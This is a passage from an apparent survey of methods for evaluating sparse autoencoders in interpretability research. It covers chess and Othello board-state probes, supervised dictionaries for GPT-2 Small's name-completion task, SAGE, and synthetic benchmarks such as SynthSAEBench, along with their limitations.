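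For chess, the researchers checked 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Coverage takes the highest F1 score that any latent achieves for each property and averages these scores. Board reconstruction can use several latents for each property. It finds latents that are at least 95% precise for a property on 1,000 games, then uses them to predict the positions in 1,000 others. The table gives the best result for each method.

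| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These scores clearly separated the trained network from the random one, which automated interpretability scores had largely failed to do for language models. These scores also ranked SAEs with 8,192 latents above those with 4,096, although L0 and loss recovered did not distinguish the two sizes.

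The difference between coverage and reconstruction shows that few of the SAEs' latents stand for exactly one piece on one square, while many are active only in particular arrangements that include that piece on that square. This could be a fault in the SAE, or the model itself might use such arrangements as units. The probes show that the model's activations contain each piece's position, but not that the model treats each position as a separate feature. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of properties reflects their own ideas about the games.

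### Supervised dictionaries

The same problem arises with ordinary language, where researchers can construct a set of features for a narrow task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order of the two. The direction for one value of an attribute is

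u = (average activation over sentences with that value) − (average over all sentences)

Adding the directions for "next name is Mary", "repeated name is John" and the order of the names to the overall average activation approximates the activation on the example. Changing Mary to Anna means subtracting the direction for Mary and adding the one for Anna. Excluding cases where making no edit would also have succeeded, such edits more than 80% of the time had the same effect as inserting activations from a sentence that had actually been changed. This is good evidence that the three attributes suit the task, but other descriptions might suit it too.

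Makelov and colleagues then tried the same edits with SAEs. They ignored the meaning of the latents to avoid penalizing an SAE for using different concepts. For each sentence, they searched for the few latents whose removal or addition brought the activation closest to the target. SAEs trained on the task's sentences could change the order and, to a small extent, the next name. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose directions were random and frozen. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

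Known features also let the researchers investigate why an SAE fails. In one part of the model, the SAEs learned many latents for the next name but few for the repeated name, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers weakened the next-name directions in the activations, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name. The stronger features had apparently been preventing the SAEs from learning the weaker ones.

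This approach relied on earlier studies of how GPT-2 Small performs the task. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for the relevant parts of a model and extended the approach to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. On a pattern-completion task, supervised edits succeeded over 80% of the time. For one group of edits on Gemma, SAEs reached 40 to 50% with 16 changes. Venhoff and colleagues call their features approximate ground truth. People still have to choose the attributes.

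### From artificial features to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark carries over to language models because it reproduces several known patterns. In both, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on probing, ordinary probes outperform SAEs, and raising L0 makes latents detect more cases but also produce more false positives. This agreement is encouraging, but the same pattern can have different causes in the benchmark and in language models.

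The SynthSAEBench paper also calls its benchmark a lower bound, because each feature in the data is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there has little hope on a real model. Results on the artificial data built by Korznikov and colleagues are a reason for caution. Matryoshka, the best design on SynthSAEBench, was among those that recovered less than a tenth of the features in that data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found only three with a similarity above 0.8. The data has no trees or correlations, and its features overlap more than twice as much as those in SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs suit data with general and specific features, so their failure on data without them is weak evidence about how they perform on language. A lower bound holds only if the artificial data includes the structure that a design relies on.

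Nobody knows how to set these properties realistically. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the amount of overlap they estimate a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have with a billion features, but the true number of features is unknown. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", and some real features may not be single directions.

Tests, like SAEs, may behave differently on artificial data than on a real model. In the artificial version of spurious correlation removal, the unwanted signal is one feature or a combination of two. Gender in biographies probably involves many latents, for names, pronouns and family roles, so removing 10 or 20 may be reasonable there even if it is excessive in the artificial test. The perfect dictionary's poor rank might therefore not carry over to real models, though the declines during training were observed on Gemma itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest developing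 designs on artificial data and then confirming them on SAEBench, but the confirmation would depend on the metrics whose validity is in question.
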